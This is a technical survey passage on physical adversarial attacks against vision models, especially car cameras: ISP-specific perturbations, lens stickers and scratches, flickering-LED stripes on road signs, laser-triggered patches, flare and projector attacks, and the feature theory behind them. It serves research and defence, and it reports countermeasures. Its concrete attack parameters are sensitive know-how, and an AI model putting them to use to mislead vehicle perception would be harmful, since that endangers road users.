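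A proxy trained only on ordinary photographs produced pictures that looked right, but attacks computed with it often failed on the real chip. It had learned how the chip treats normal images, not how it treats small adversarial changes to them. Phan and colleagues corrected this in three steps:

1. They used the proxy to compute adversarial changes of various strengths to the images they wanted to attack.
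2. They ran the altered RAW images through the real ISP and kept its output.
3. They trained the proxy further on these pairs, so that it became accurate in the neighbourhood of the attack.

In one example, the target label for a photograph of a snowbird was "Shetland". The real pipeline still output "snowbird" under an attack computed with the earlier proxy, but an attack computed with the refined proxy made it output "Shetland" with 89% confidence.

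The attack itself balances two aims in one objective:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; L\big(\hat{f}(x+\delta),\, t\big) + \sum_{i} \lambda_i \, L\big(\hat{f}_i(x+\delta),\, f_i(x)\big)$$

- $x$ is the RAW image and $\delta$ the change to it, with no reading altered by more than $\epsilon$.
- $\hat{f}$ is the pipeline under attack: the proxy for its ISP, followed by the classifier. Each $\hat{f}_i$ is the same for a camera that the attack should leave alone.
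- $t$ is the wrong label that the designer wants.
- $f_i(x)$ is the set of probabilities that camera $i$ gave for the unaltered image.
- $L$ measures the mismatch between two answers, and the weights $\lambda_i$ were all set to 1.

The part before the sum pushes the output for the chosen camera towards the wrong label. The sum penalises any change in the output for the other cameras. The optimiser alternated between a step for the chosen camera and a step for the others, which worked better than minimising the total directly.

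For comparison, Phan and colleagues also ran the attack without the sum. Success below is the share of images that received the intended wrong label, and transfer is the share that another camera misclassified, taking the worst affected of the other three:

| ISP under attack | Success, no sum | Highest transfer, no sum | Success, full objective | Highest transfer, full objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
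| Movidius Myriad 2 | 93.5% | 39.7% | 92.2% | 4.3% |
| ARM Mali C71 | 94.4% | 34.3% | 93.8% | 4.8% |
| Demosaicing and bilateral filter | 97.3% | 94.3% | 97.3% | 4.7% |
| Demosaicing only | 98.2% | 40.4% | 98.2% | 4.8% |

The 92% fooling rate in the paper's abstract matches the Myriad result. Making the attack specific to one camera barely reduced its success rate. In the columns without the sum, an attack on either hardware ISP misled the other in only about a third of images, so these attacks were partly camera-specific even though nobody had designed them to be.

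The paper's term "physical ISP attack" is misleading because the researchers added the changes to the RAW data after a real camera had captured the photographs. A sticker couldn't produce those changes, so the 92% doesn't measure the effect of an adversarial physical scene.

In the lens experiment, a camera on a tripod photographed the altered image on a monitor. Both setups used the same sensor, ISP and classifier, but one had a commercial Fujinon lens and the other a simple three-element lens made for the study. The proxy had to imitate every step from the monitor to the finished picture. Attacks designed for the Fujinon lens succeeded on 90.7% of images and those designed for the three-element lens on 91.5%, but each misled the camera with the other lens in about 5% of cases. The attack patterns had distinctive textures at particular levels of detail, which Phan and colleagues interpret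 as a sign that the optimiser used stripe widths that one lens passes and the other suppresses.

That test passed light through a real lens, but a monitor at a fixed distance, directly in front of the camera, is an easy scene. A pattern that depends on exact stripe widths at the sensor would probably stop being camera-specific as soon as the camera moved, because moving changes all the widths.

The general lesson that attacks work better when designed with a model of the camera seems more robust. On their project page, Phan and colleagues report that, for the three-element lens and the ARM chip, an attack designed on the assumption that the camera would preserve the pattern succeeded 0.1% of the time, while one designed with a model of the camera succeeded up to 95% of the time. Both used the same optimiser and the same limit on pixel changes.

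Cameras can also make an attack stronger than its designer intended. Phan and colleagues attacked a classifier that other researchers had hardened against changes of up to 16 brightness levels per pixel. The attack kept to that limit on the monitor, but the optics and ISP amplified the pattern beyond it, and 58.2% of attacks succeeded, compared with 26.6% in the classifier's original evaluation. This didn't violate the classifier's guarantee, which covered only changes within the limit. But a guarantee about pixels at the network's input is little evidence of robustness to a pattern in front of the lens unless someone has measured how the camera changes that pattern.

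Lenses and in-camera processing affect some patterns more than others. The large black and white stickers that Eykholt and colleagues put on stop signs are mostly broad shapes, which nearly any lens and ISP will preserve at close range.

### Marks on the lens

A designer with access to the camera can also put the pattern on the lens. This is a borderline case of an adversarial scene, and it shows clearly what a blurred pattern can do.

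Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial camera stickers*, placed a mostly transparent sticker with a few small coloured dots over a camera lens. A dot so close to the lens is far out of focus. It blocks some of the light on its way to a region of the sensor and lets the rest past, so it appears in the picture as a large, faint, soft-edged spot. For each pixel $(i,j)$,

$$x'(i,j) = \big(1-\alpha(i,j)\big)\,x(i,j) + \alpha(i,j)\,\gamma$$

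where $x$ is the original picture, $\gamma$ the dot's colour and $\alpha$ its opacity, which is highest at the centre of the spot and fades outwards. With $\alpha = 0.3$ and a black dot, a pixel of brightness 200 drops to 140. Printing a smaller dot doesn't produce finer detail. Below a certain size, the spot stays as wide as before and only becomes fainter.

A sticker on the lens cannot produce the pixel-sized noise of a digital attack. Li and colleagues photographed real dots to learn which spots the camera could produce, then let the optimiser choose only the dots' positions and colours. The same sticker had to work for every picture of a given kind of object, from any angle.

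They tested five combinations of object and wrong label on videos of 1,000 frames each, with a ResNet-50 classifier whose internals they could inspect. The classifier gave the intended wrong label in 43% to 61% of frames and the correct one in 19% to 33%. For example, it called a keyboard a mouse in 548 frames and a keyboard in 271. The videos have no published baseline without the sticker, so awkward angles may explain some of the lost accuracy. They are less likely to explain the intended wrong labels, because the classifier never gave those labels to unaltered images in digital tests on ImageNet pictures.

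*AdvRain* (Guesmi, Hanif and Shafique, 2023) replaced the coloured spots with imitation raindrops, which blur and bend small areas of the picture. A program tried many random positions, concentrating on the areas that mattered most to the classifier's answer, and kept the positions that caused the most errors. With 20 drops, the accuracy of the classifier VGG-19 fell from 100% to 59% on the chosen ImageNet classes. The drop was larger for a breed of hound, which resembles many other breeds in ImageNet, than for parrots.

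All these drops were simulated. Guesmi and colleagues propose printing them on a translucent sticker, but this might not work because a drop of water refracts light, while the dots Li and colleagues printed tinted part of the image.

In an abstract in USENIX's *VehicleSec '26 Technical Sessions* (2026), Calipari, Kühr and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich describe a film over the sensor that bends incoming light by a fixed angle. The camera still takes a recognisable picture, but of a region to one side of where the car's software assumes the camera is pointing. A 20-degree shift would make a car 20 metres straight ahead appear about 7 metres to the left or right.

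The film also works on lidar, which measures distance with laser light. In laboratory tests and on a research vehicle, shifts of 20 degrees significantly affected camera-based detection of lane markings and lidar-based estimates of the car's own movement. The confidence of object detectors hardly changed, which makes sense because a shifted car still looks like a car. A system therefore can't rely on low confidence as a warning. Laskov (2026) points out in *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches* that the attack requires someone to touch the vehicle, although both sensors are accessible from outside.

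### Designed flaws and ordinary ones

Lenses get wet, dirty and scratched without an adversary, so it is useful to compare designed flaws with accidental ones of the same kind. In one example, Guesmi and colleagues found that random raindrops lowered accuracy by 3%, a poorly chosen arrangement by 23%, and the arrangement their search selected by 60%. Even the random drops were simulated, so this is evidence about the effect of drop position more than about real rain.

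He, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth*, made a more thorough comparison with scratches. When a bright light such as a headlamp shines on a scratched lens or lens cover, the scratch scatters some of the light into a streak across the image. The researchers optimised scratches so that this streak would mislead monocular depth estimation, in which a model predicts distances from a single image. They simulated the scratches on recorded driving scenes and did the same for random scratches drawn from the same range of shapes. At night, the estimated distance to the target vehicle changed as follows:

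| Depth model | Random scratches, mean | Designed to make it look closer | Designed to make it look farther |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonoDepth2 | −7.8% | −29.1% | +8.5% |
| md4all | −3.3% | −32.4% | +23.0% |
| DCPI-Depth | +6.2% | −8.8% | +35.9% |

The designed scratches had a larger effect than the random ones in every case, but the margin ranged from about tenfold to almost nothing. Random scratches affected MonoDepth2 nearly as much as scratches designed to make the vehicle look farther away, but they made it look closer. The means in the table probably understate the effect a single random scratch can have, because scratches that make the vehicle look closer partly cancel out those that make it look farther away.

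He and colleagues then engraved real covers and filmed an approaching car with a scratched and a clean camera side by side. By day, the distance estimates from two clean cameras agreed to within about 1.5%. In the strongest case, the scratched cover raised the estimate by almost 30%, from the clean camera's roughly 20 metres to 26. At night even the clean pair disagreed, by 3.3% with one model and 5.7% with another, probably because the headlights caused slightly different flare in each lens. When the car's lights were off, the same scratched cover shifted the average estimate by only 0.1% and 1.6%.

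Exposure complicates the comparison. Headlamps against a dark road can exceed the range of brightness that a camera's sensor can record at once. The bright area then saturates, and its detail is lost before the image reaches the ISP. *Remote Perception Attacks against Camera-based Object Recognition Systems and Countermeasures* (2023) describes how an adversary can exploit auto-exposure and lens flare with projected patterns, but ordinary headlights can be enough to cause a failure. With the car's lights aimed straight at the cameras, the detector missed the car 100% of the time through the scratched cover and 6.1% of the time through the clean one. With high beams, the detector missed it 100% of the time through both.

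## How can light and shutter timing change what the camera records?

Anyone at the scene would have noticed the dazzling headlamps that He and colleagues filmed. But cameras and eyes average light over different lengths of time and respond differently to colour, so a lamp can also produce a pattern that appears in a photograph but that a person looking at the same object does not see.

### Stripes from a flickering lamp

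Many LED lamps switch on and off hundreds of times a second. *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) puts the limit of human flicker perception at 50 to 90 flashes per second (Hz), so a lamp flashing at 500 Hz looks steady.

A camera with a rolling shutter records a flickering lamp as stripes. In the car camera that Guo and colleagues tested, each row of pixels starts its exposure 30 microseconds after the row above. One cycle of a 500 Hz lamp lasts 2,000 microseconds, so the pattern repeats about every 67 rows. If the lamp is on for half of each cycle, about 33 bright rows alternate with about 33 dark ones, and a 1,088-row picture contains about 16 pairs of stripes.

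Engineers use this effect to send signals from lamps to cameras. *Visible Light Communication using Led-Based AR Markers for Robot Localization* (2026) gives the width of one bright band in rows as

$$w = \frac{n}{T} \times \frac{1}{2f}$$

where $n$ is the number of rows and $f$ the flicker frequency. (The paper calls $T$ the exposure time, but the formula only works if $T$ is the time the camera takes to scan all $n$ rows.)

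Exposure time matters in a different way. Each row collects light for a while, so what it records is an average over part of the lamp's cycle:

$$I(x,y) = I_{amb}(x,y) + I_{sig}(x,y)\, g(y), \qquad g(y) = \frac{1}{t_e}\int_{t_y}^{t_y+t_e} f(t)\,dt$$

- $I_{amb}$ is the picture under the surrounding light alone.
- $I_{sig}$ is what the flickering lamp would add if it stayed fully on.
- $f(t)$ is here the lamp's brightness at time $t$, from 0 to 1.
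- $t_y$ is the moment when row $y$ starts its exposure, and $t_e$ is how long the exposure lasts.

For the 500 Hz lamp, $g$ ranges from 0 to 1 at an exposure of 1/1000 s, because some rows are exposed only during the "on" half of a cycle and others only during the "off" half. At 1/500 s, every row is exposed for exactly one full cycle, so $g$ is 0.5 everywhere and the stripes disappear. At 3/1000 s, faint stripes return, with $g$ between one third and two thirds.

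Ordinary mains-powered lamps also flicker, so they can produce the same effect without an adversary. This may be uncommon on roads, though. Guo and colleagues looked for stripes from street lighting on traffic signs in a city and found none.

### From stripes to a wrong label

Sayles, Hooda and colleagues (2021) were the first to cause misclassification this way, in *Invisible Perturbations*. They lit objects with coloured LEDs, photographed them with a phone, and classified the photographs with a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet.

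The phone took its pictures without any coordination with the lamp, so the stripes could land at any height in the image. Sayles and colleagues handled this with expectation over transformation, adding a random vertical shift to the usual changes of viewpoint:

$$\min_{f} \; \mathbb{E}_{C,T,\delta}\; J\big(M(C(T(I_{amb}) + T(I_{sig})\, g(y+\delta))),\, k\big)$$

Here $\delta$ is the shift, $T$ a change of viewpoint or lighting, and $C$ an error in how the LEDs produce colour or the camera records it. $J$ measures how far model $M$'s answer is from $k$, the wrong label the designer wants. The optimiser adjusts $f$, the lamp's brightness over time, whereas the designer of a sticker would adjust ink.

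Each stripe runs across the lit scene in a single translucent colour, so the designer can't draw shapes or target just any wrong label. Sayles and colleagues first checked which wrong labels the classifier could most easily be made to give each object, then targeted those. In simulation, stripes meant to make a coffee mug register as "perfume" worked in 99% of views, and stripes meant to make it register as "ping-pong ball" worked in 79%. Stripes meant to make a rifle register as "binoculars" worked in only 35%.

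The classifier labelled the mug "perfume" in 84% of 167 photographs taken with the real phone and lamp, from varying angles and distances, at an exposure of 1/2000 s. It had labelled the mug correctly in every baseline photograph. The attack stopped working at exposures longer than 1/250 s and weakened as the surrounding light grew stronger relative to the LEDs. Optimising one signal for widely different lighting conditions failed, so the researchers computed a separate signal for each lighting level. They expected such attacks mainly in dim or controlled indoor settings.

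### Keeping the error stable on a moving car

One misread photograph might be enough to fool a face-recognition gate, but a car takes about 30 pictures a second. If it reads a sign as "stop", "priority road" and "no entry" in quick succession, its software has an easy clue that something is wrong. Guo and colleagues therefore designed their system, GhostStripe, to produce the same wrong label over many frames.

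The stripes on a sign change from frame to frame for two reasons. The lamp's signal repeats out of step with the camera's frame rate, so the stripes roll up or down the picture. The sign also moves and grows in the picture as the car approaches, so even stripes that stayed still in the picture would fall on different parts of the sign.

The simpler version, GhostStripe1, matches the signal to the camera's frame rate and tracks the car's position so it can stretch the pattern to fit the sign. The stripes stay in place, but at a random height, so the designer can't predict which wrong label will result. GhostStripe2 also detects the start of each frame through a sensor on the camera's power cable. This lets the designer choose the wrong label, but it requires access to the victim's car.

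Guo and colleagues tested both versions on a real road, with standard signs and a car driving at about 10 km/h on partly cloudy days. The camera was the default main camera in the reference design of Apollo, Baidu's self-driving platform. The sign classifier made no errors on their own videos without the attack. These are average results for a stop sign, where the designers had full access to the classifier:

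| Light on the sign | Frames misread | Frames with the main wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Random coloured stripes | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| Method of Sayles and colleagues, no timing | 54.5% | 22.4% |
| GhostStripe1 | 81.5% | about 50% |
| GhostStripe2, not tracking the car | 48.2% | 35.3% |
| GhostStripe2 | at least 89.5% in every run | 83.2% |

The main wrong label is the most frequent one in a run or, for GhostStripe2, the intended one ("priority road"). The 94% in the paper's abstract comes from GhostStripe1's best run. In a typical run, only about half the frames shared a wrong label, which is much less stable than the abstract suggests. Random stripes had no effect, so odd colours alone don't explain the errors.

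The stripes weaken with distance because the sign covers fewer rows of the image while the blur between stripes stays the same width. At an exposure of 1/1000 s, neighbouring rows share so much light that each edge between stripes smears over about 33 rows. With this camera's focal length of about 4,000 pixels, a sign 75 cm tall covers 300 rows at 10 metres but only 100 at 30 metres, which leaves room for far fewer distinct stripes. GhostStripe2 produced its intended label in over 80% of frames within 25 metres, but in 46.7% when the sign first came into view at about 32 metres.

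The team varied one condition at a time on a one-tenth-scale laboratory copy of the road, lit by studio lamps. With exposures of 1/750 s or shorter, GhostStripe2 worked across the whole range of distances. At 1/500 s it worked well only within the equivalent of 17.5 metres, and at 1/250 s it never produced the intended label. Brighter surroundings also weakened it, and the researchers noted that direct sunlight on a sign could exceed 100,000 lux (a dim room has about 50). Changing the speed between 10 and 30 km/h made no noticeable difference.

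GhostStripe1 worked less well on some signs. In a stationary test, it made the classifier misread the triangular "yield" sign in 54.8% of frames when the attacker had full access to the classifier, and in none with black-box access. The team couldn't test whether a misread sign would cause a crash, because they knew of no publicly available driving software that acted on signs read by the camera.

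### Removing the stripes

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign*, added a software countermeasure called GhostBuster. Real signs rarely have straight horizontal colour boundaries across their whole width, so the program compares the colour of each row of pixels with the next and raises an alarm if it finds too many such boundaries. On images from the road, it detected 95.9% of striped signs and raised false alarms on 1.5% of clean ones. A neural network trained on synthetic stripes detected every synthetic test case but only 73.8% of the real ones.

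After an alarm, a second network repaints the sign without stripes. The classifier then correctly identified 70.8% of the signs it had previously misclassified. It also correctly identified every clean sign after repainting, so a false alarm does little harm. Both steps together take 24.4 milliseconds, which fits between two frames at 30 frames per second.

GhostBuster's results over whole drives are less reassuring. It brought misreadings below 20% of frames in 52.9% of the runs, so in nearly half of them the classifier still misread at least a fifth of the frames. It is also designed specifically to detect colourful horizontal stripes, and Guo and colleagues do not offer it as a general defence.

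A different alarm, triggered when labels change too often, catches more attacks only at settings that also produce more false alarms. It missed 73.3% of GhostStripe2 attacks when its false alarm rate was below 0.2%, and still missed about 30% when that rate was 5.3%.

A global shutter prevents stripes by exposing all rows at once, so every row receives the same part of the lamp's cycle. Flicker can still brighten or tint the whole frame. A global shutter needs extra storage in the sensor, often a small memory in each pixel, and rolling shutters remain common in cars because they balance cost against image quality. Exposing the rows in random order would scatter the stripes, but it would also require a new kind of sensor.

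Adding a second camera gives only limited protection. Stripes tuned to one camera usually fail on another, but Apollo gives priority to its telephoto camera when it reads traffic lights. If a car did the same for signs, an attacker could target that camera alone. Long lenses are also more vulnerable because the sign covers more rows of the image.

### Lasers aimed at the lens

GhostStripe needs a sign to reflect its light, but a laser aimed into the lens can produce a stripe directly. *Fool the Stoplight* (2025), a study of printed patches near traffic lights, describes earlier work in which a laser made a camera system identify a red light as green or a green light as red. Changing green to red worked better, and this is the safer error because it stops the car. The laser had to follow the car and stay synchronized with its camera.

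*L-HAWK* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a laser stripe to trigger a printed adversarial patch. An ordinary patch affects every passing car, so somebody is likely to notice it. L-HAWK's patch is meant to stay harmless until a laser adds a coloured stripe to the camera image of one targeted car. An optimiser designs the patch and stripe together to produce this effect. Laser light scatters inside the lens in ways that are hard to simulate, so the researchers recorded the scatter by subtracting frames taken without the laser from frames taken with it. In digital tests, using the recorded scatter raised the average success rate from 41.8% to 94.4%.

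In the paper's headline result, 91.9% at 50 metres, the distance is from the laser to the car. The patch was never more than 15 metres away. The rate covers the best 50 consecutive frames out of about 300, with the car moving at 5 km/h. It includes only attacks that hide a stop sign or create a false one, and it matches the results only for patches tested on the detector they were designed against. When patches tested on other detectors are included, the same measure is 93.6% for hiding and 45.6% for creating. Hiding may be easier partly because green laser light drowns out the red of a stop sign, whatever the patch looks like.

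Speed mattered more for this laser attack than for GhostStripe, because the laser has to stay on the lens. Across all frames, the success rate for creating a false sign fell from 85.3% at 10 km/h to 52% at 50 km/h.

### Flare and automatic exposure

A bright light can also add a shape to the camera's image without flickering. Each glass surface in a lens reflects a little of the light that reaches it. Some of that light bounces twice and reaches the sensor in the wrong place, where it forms a faint copy of the source called a ghost. If the source is a projector, the ghost can contain the projected picture. GhostImage, a 2020 attack by Man, Li and Gerdes, used this to insert patterns such as a stop sign into a camera's view.

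Automatic exposure makes the ghost more useful to the designer. Suppose the real scene has a brightness of 100 on a scale of 0 to 255, and the ghost adds 20. A projector ten times as strong would add 200, and at a fixed exposure the sum would saturate to white. But a camera that responds to the glare by cutting its exposure to a quarter records the scene at 25 and the ghost at 50, so the ghost keeps its detail and is twice as bright as the scene behind it.

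In *Why Don't You Clean Your Glasses?*, Han, Chan and colleagues (2023) consider GhostImage sensitive to surrounding light and hard to use against a moving camera. The projector has to stay pointed into the lens, and a small change of angle moves the ghost.

Many cameras now take a short exposure for bright areas and a longer one for shadows, then merge them, a technique known as high dynamic range (HDR). Merging assumes that the light stays the same throughout. Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) broke that assumption in *Lights, Camera, Attack* with regular pulses of light, which fall unevenly on the long and short exposures. The merged picture can then come out dark despite the extra light. On one home security camera, steady light raised the median brightness from 11.2 to 68.2 and irregular flashing raised it to 81.5, but regular pulses lowered it to 9.0.

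The effect varied widely between cameras. Half of an iPhone's frames were at least 80% darker than under steady light, while other cameras produced brighter pictures. Using steady light as the baseline makes the darkening look larger, and the security camera's picture was only slightly darker than with no added light. A camera that didn't merge exposures also lost at least half its brightness in 27% of frames, so merging cannot explain the whole effect.

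### Colour from a projector

A projector can also shine a pattern onto an object, in the same place where someone might otherwise put a sticker. The colour that the camera then records depends on the lamps, the surface and the sensor together:

$$c_k = \int \big(A(\lambda) + L(\lambda)\big)\, R(\lambda)\, S_k(\lambda)\, d\lambda$$

At each wavelength $\lambda$, $A$ is the ambient light, $L$ is the light from the projector, $R$ is the fraction of light that the surface reflects, and $S_k$ is the sensitivity of the red, green or blue pixels.

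Suppose the red paint of a stop sign reflects 60% of red light and 5% of green, while its white lettering reflects 80% of both. A green beam brightens the lettering sixteen times as much as the paint, so a green shape projected across the sign almost disappears on the paint. A red beam brightens the two almost equally. The sensor's colour filters overlap, which blurs the difference between red and green light a little further. Sayles and colleagues noted that purely red light also registers in the green and blue channels.

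Some cameras also record infrared light, which people cannot see. Guo and colleagues describe an attack that reflected an infrared laser off traffic signs. Cameras without an infrared filter recorded a purple or magenta spot.

A projector can only add light, so daylight is a serious obstacle. If it puts 500 lux on a sign under 120 lux of surrounding light, the lit area becomes about five times as bright as before. On a cloudy day, with 20,000 lux of surrounding light, the same projection makes the area only 2.5% brighter. Lovisotto and colleagues projected patterns onto objects, using a small neural network to predict the resulting colours. According to Han and colleagues, the Lovisotto team's method was effective only up to 120 lux in that team's tests.

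Han and colleagues modelled the chain from light source to picture more fully in a system called EvilEye. It places a small transparent display in front of the lens instead of lighting the object, which makes it a borderline case like the lens stickers described earlier. The team showed 10,000 random patterns of coloured dots on the display, photographed them, and trained a network to predict the photograph from the pattern. The network learned the display's spectrum, the sensor's sensitivity and the blur together. Its squared error was about 1/45 that of a simpler network of the kind Lovisotto and colleagues had used.

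On model signs 3 cm wide, EvilEye made a classifier give a wrong label in every frame at up to 600 lux and in 88.7% of frames at 3,000 lux. The paper also reports over 80% in direct sunlight, at 60,000 lux, but for that test the researchers put a dark filter in front of the display, which blocked about 90% of the light from the scene and none from the display.

### Darkness, distance and knowledge of the camera

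These attacks differ in what they demand of the surroundings and of the designer:

| Attack | Surrounding light | Distance | Knowledge of the camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes on a road sign (GhostStripe) | Worked on partly cloudy days; weaker in bright light | Best within 25 m | Lens, sensor, frame rate and exposure |
| Laser and patch (L-HAWK) | Tested from 119 to 2,237 lux | Laser at 50 m, patch within 15 m | A camera of the same model to practise on |
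| Pulses against merged exposures | Strong at night, under 8% change by day (simulated) | Falls sharply beyond about 10 m (simulated) | Almost none |
| Projection onto an object | Up to 120 lux | Limited by the beam's brightness | Its response to projected colours |
| Display at the lens (EvilEye) | Up to 3,000 lux, more with a filter | Must be attached to the camera | Training on that particular camera |

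Knowing more about a camera mainly gives an attacker more control over the error. Domeke and colleagues needed to know very little about their cameras, but they could only spoil the picture, and the effect differed on each device. To produce a particular wrong label, GhostStripe2 needed a detailed model of the camera and a sensor on the camera's cable.

Darkness helps every attack in the table because they all add light. But it also tends to weaken rolling-shutter stripes, because cameras usually lengthen their exposures in dim light and long exposures blur the stripes. Guo and colleagues argue that a car camera usually needs exposures shorter than 1/500 s anyway, to keep moving objects sharp. That is plausible by day, but at night, when the lamp would stand out most against the ambient light, a camera with such a short exposure would capture very little light.

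## Which learned features do these scenes exploit?

A stop sign lit with coloured stripes still looks like a stop sign to a driver, who recognises it by its outline and the word on it. The stripes can change a classifier's output only if training has tied its labels to features that the stripes alter. Researchers need experiments to identify those features because nobody programmed them into the network.

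### Useful and fragile features

A feature is a property of an image that a network measures on the way to its answer. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define it as a function that takes an image and returns a number, such as how furry the image looks. A classifier with two classes then multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results, and picks a class by the sign of the total:

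$$C(x) = \text{sgn}\Big(b + \sum_{f} w_f \cdot f(x)\Big)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $f(x)$ the value of one feature, $w_f$ its weight and $b$ a constant. In a deep network, the earlier layers compute the features and the last layer does this sum.

Training adjusts all of this to reduce errors on the training images, and it gives no extra credit for features that a person would choose. Ilyas and colleagues call a feature useful if it correlates with the correct label $y$ (which is +1 or −1), and robust if it still does after someone has altered the image in the most damaging way that a set of permitted changes $\Delta$ allows:

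$$\text{useful: } \mathbb{E}[y \cdot f(x)] \ge \rho > 0 \qquad \text{robust: } \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

They argue that ordinary photographs contain many features that are useful but not robust, and that networks learn them because they help.

It may seem odd that a feature could predict labels well and still be easy to flip. Suppose that in dog photographs, 5,000 particular pixels are on average half a brightness level brighter than usual and another 5,000 are half a level darker, and that cat photographs show the reverse. Nobody would notice this. But a network can add up the first group and subtract the second, which gives about +5,000 for a dog and −5,000 for a cat. If the pixels otherwise vary independently by about 20 levels, that variation mostly cancels out and shifts the sum by only about 2,000. The sign of the sum therefore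 identifies the animal more than 99% of the time. Changing each pixel by a single level in the right direction moves the sum by 10,000, which turns a typical dog into a typical cat. (Neighbouring pixels in real photographs are not independent, so real features are messier than this.)

Whether a feature counts as robust depends on which changes to the image are allowed. A feature that survives a change of one brightness level at every pixel may be easy to trigger with a bright sticker, which can change a few hundred pixels by any amount. This may be why the toaster patch of Brown and colleagues worked better than a photograph of a real toaster at getting images classified as toasters.

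### Training on wrong labels

If networks really use features that people can't see, a network should be able to learn from those features alone. Ilyas and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, starting with a network that they had trained in the normal way:

1. They chose a wrong class for each training image.
2. They altered the image very slightly, until the trained network assigned it to that class.
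3. They stored the altered image with the wrong class as its label.
4. They trained a new network from scratch on these images and tested it on normal photographs with correct labels.

To a person, the new training set looks completely mislabelled. In one version the researchers picked the wrong classes at random. In the other they followed a fixed rule, so that every dog, for instance, became a frog. They did the same with a reduced version of ImageNet. This is how often the new networks classified normal photographs correctly:

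| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Normal photographs | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random wrong labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, wrong labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The last row is the most informative, even though its numbers are the lowest. A network that had learned only the visible features would have labelled every normal dog "frog" and scored close to zero. To score 43.7%, the network must have learned the faint frog features that step 2 added to pictures of dogs, and those features must also occur in real frogs.

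This may also explain transfer, where an adversarial example made for one network also fools another. Two networks that learn from similar photographs will probably learn similar fragile features, so a pattern that triggers them in one network will trigger them in the other. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the altered images. The designs that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by the original network's adversarial examples.

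A companion experiment has held up less well. The researchers rebuilt the training images to keep only the features a hardened network used, and found that normal training on these images produced a fairly robust classifier. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, testing it with attacks that could change each pixel by up to 8 brightness levels. Their network classified only 2.0% of the attacked images correctly, compared with 61.6% for a network trained on adversarial examples. They found that the rebuilt images still contained fragile features.

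### Are some adversarial examples just bugs?

*A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) collects six comments on the paper from researchers invited by the online journal Distill. Two of them, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, were sceptical at first, but both reproduced the result with mislabelled images. Goh also checked whether visible features had leaked into the altered images. He found a small contribution from this leakage when the labels were random and no evidence of one when they followed a fixed rule.

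The reply *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that a network can learn from wrongly labeled images without adversarial alterations. Wallace trained a network briefly, to 63.1% accuracy, and had it label its own training images. He kept only the 18,768 images it mislabeled, unaltered and with the labels it gave them. A new network trained only on these images reached 49.7% accuracy on the normal test. On Wallace's reading, wrong labels leak information about the model that produced them, and the experiment with altered images is one case of this. Ilyas and colleagues answered that the leaked information is the model's features, as they had originally argued.

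A more serious problem is that some adversarial examples are quirks of a single network and have nothing to do with the data, as Nakkiran (2019) showed in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. He looked for alterations that fooled one network while leaving the answers of ten similar networks correct. These fooled the target network 98.6% of the time, about as often as ordinary adversarial examples, but they fooled a freshly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary ones. When he repeated the mislabelling experiment with them, the new network's accuracy on normal photographs was 2.5%, compared with 23.7% with ordinary adversarial examples. Ilyas and colleagues accepted this and replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features.

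Crawford and colleagues measured how often attacks exploit bugs in a single network rather than features of the data. They trained four more copies of the network from different random starting points. If an alteration changes the copies' answers about as much as swapping in an image of another class would, it is probably using features of the data. If the copies' answers hardly change, it is exploiting a bug in the original network. Bugs accounted for a sizable share of the successful attacks when the permitted change was very small, while stronger attacks mostly used features.

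Another of their tests matters more for physical scenes. They flipped, cropped, slightly rotated and recoloured adversarial images at random, as they had done with normal images during training. Ordinary adversarial examples kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time, but in 85.7% of cases the bugs reverted to the original label. A camera that approaches a sign makes similar changes in every frame. A pattern that works from many positions, or on several networks, therefore probably relies on features, and an optimiser that averages over viewpoints will tend to discard bugs along the way. (The test used image files, so this is an inference about printed patterns.)

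It is also debatable whether fragile features are features of the world. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) compared networks trained on images that contained only fragile features with networks trained on normal images. On Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, the fragile features gave 64.5% of the normal accuracy with ordinary training on labels, but only 14.1% with a diffusion model, which learns by removing noise from images. Robust features gave 88.0% and 86.1% respectively. Li and colleagues conclude that fragile features are shortcuts that suit one way of training. That seems right, but a classifier trained that way would still be vulnerable to attacks that exploit them.

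### Interference between features

According to one recent proposal, unrelated things can trigger a feature so easily because networks store more features than they can keep separate. ResNet-18, for example, classifies images into 1,000 ImageNet classes using only 512 numbers. If each feature is a direction in the space of those numbers, at most 512 features can be at right angles to each other, and any more have to overlap. This overlap is called superposition.

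When the network reads off how strongly feature $j$ is present, it also picks up a little of every feature that overlaps with it:

$$v_j^\top h = a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i \,(v_j^\top v_i)$$

Here $h$ is the list of numbers in the layer, $a_i$ is how strongly feature $i$ is present, and $v_j^\top v_i$ is the overlap between two directions, each of length 1. A normal image contains only a few features, so the sum on the right stays small. But suppose a pattern weakly triggers 20 features, each at a strength of 0.5 and with an overlap of 0.1 with the feature for "speed limit". Together they add 20 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 1 to the sum, as much as if that feature were fully present, even if the pattern looks nothing like a speed limit sign.

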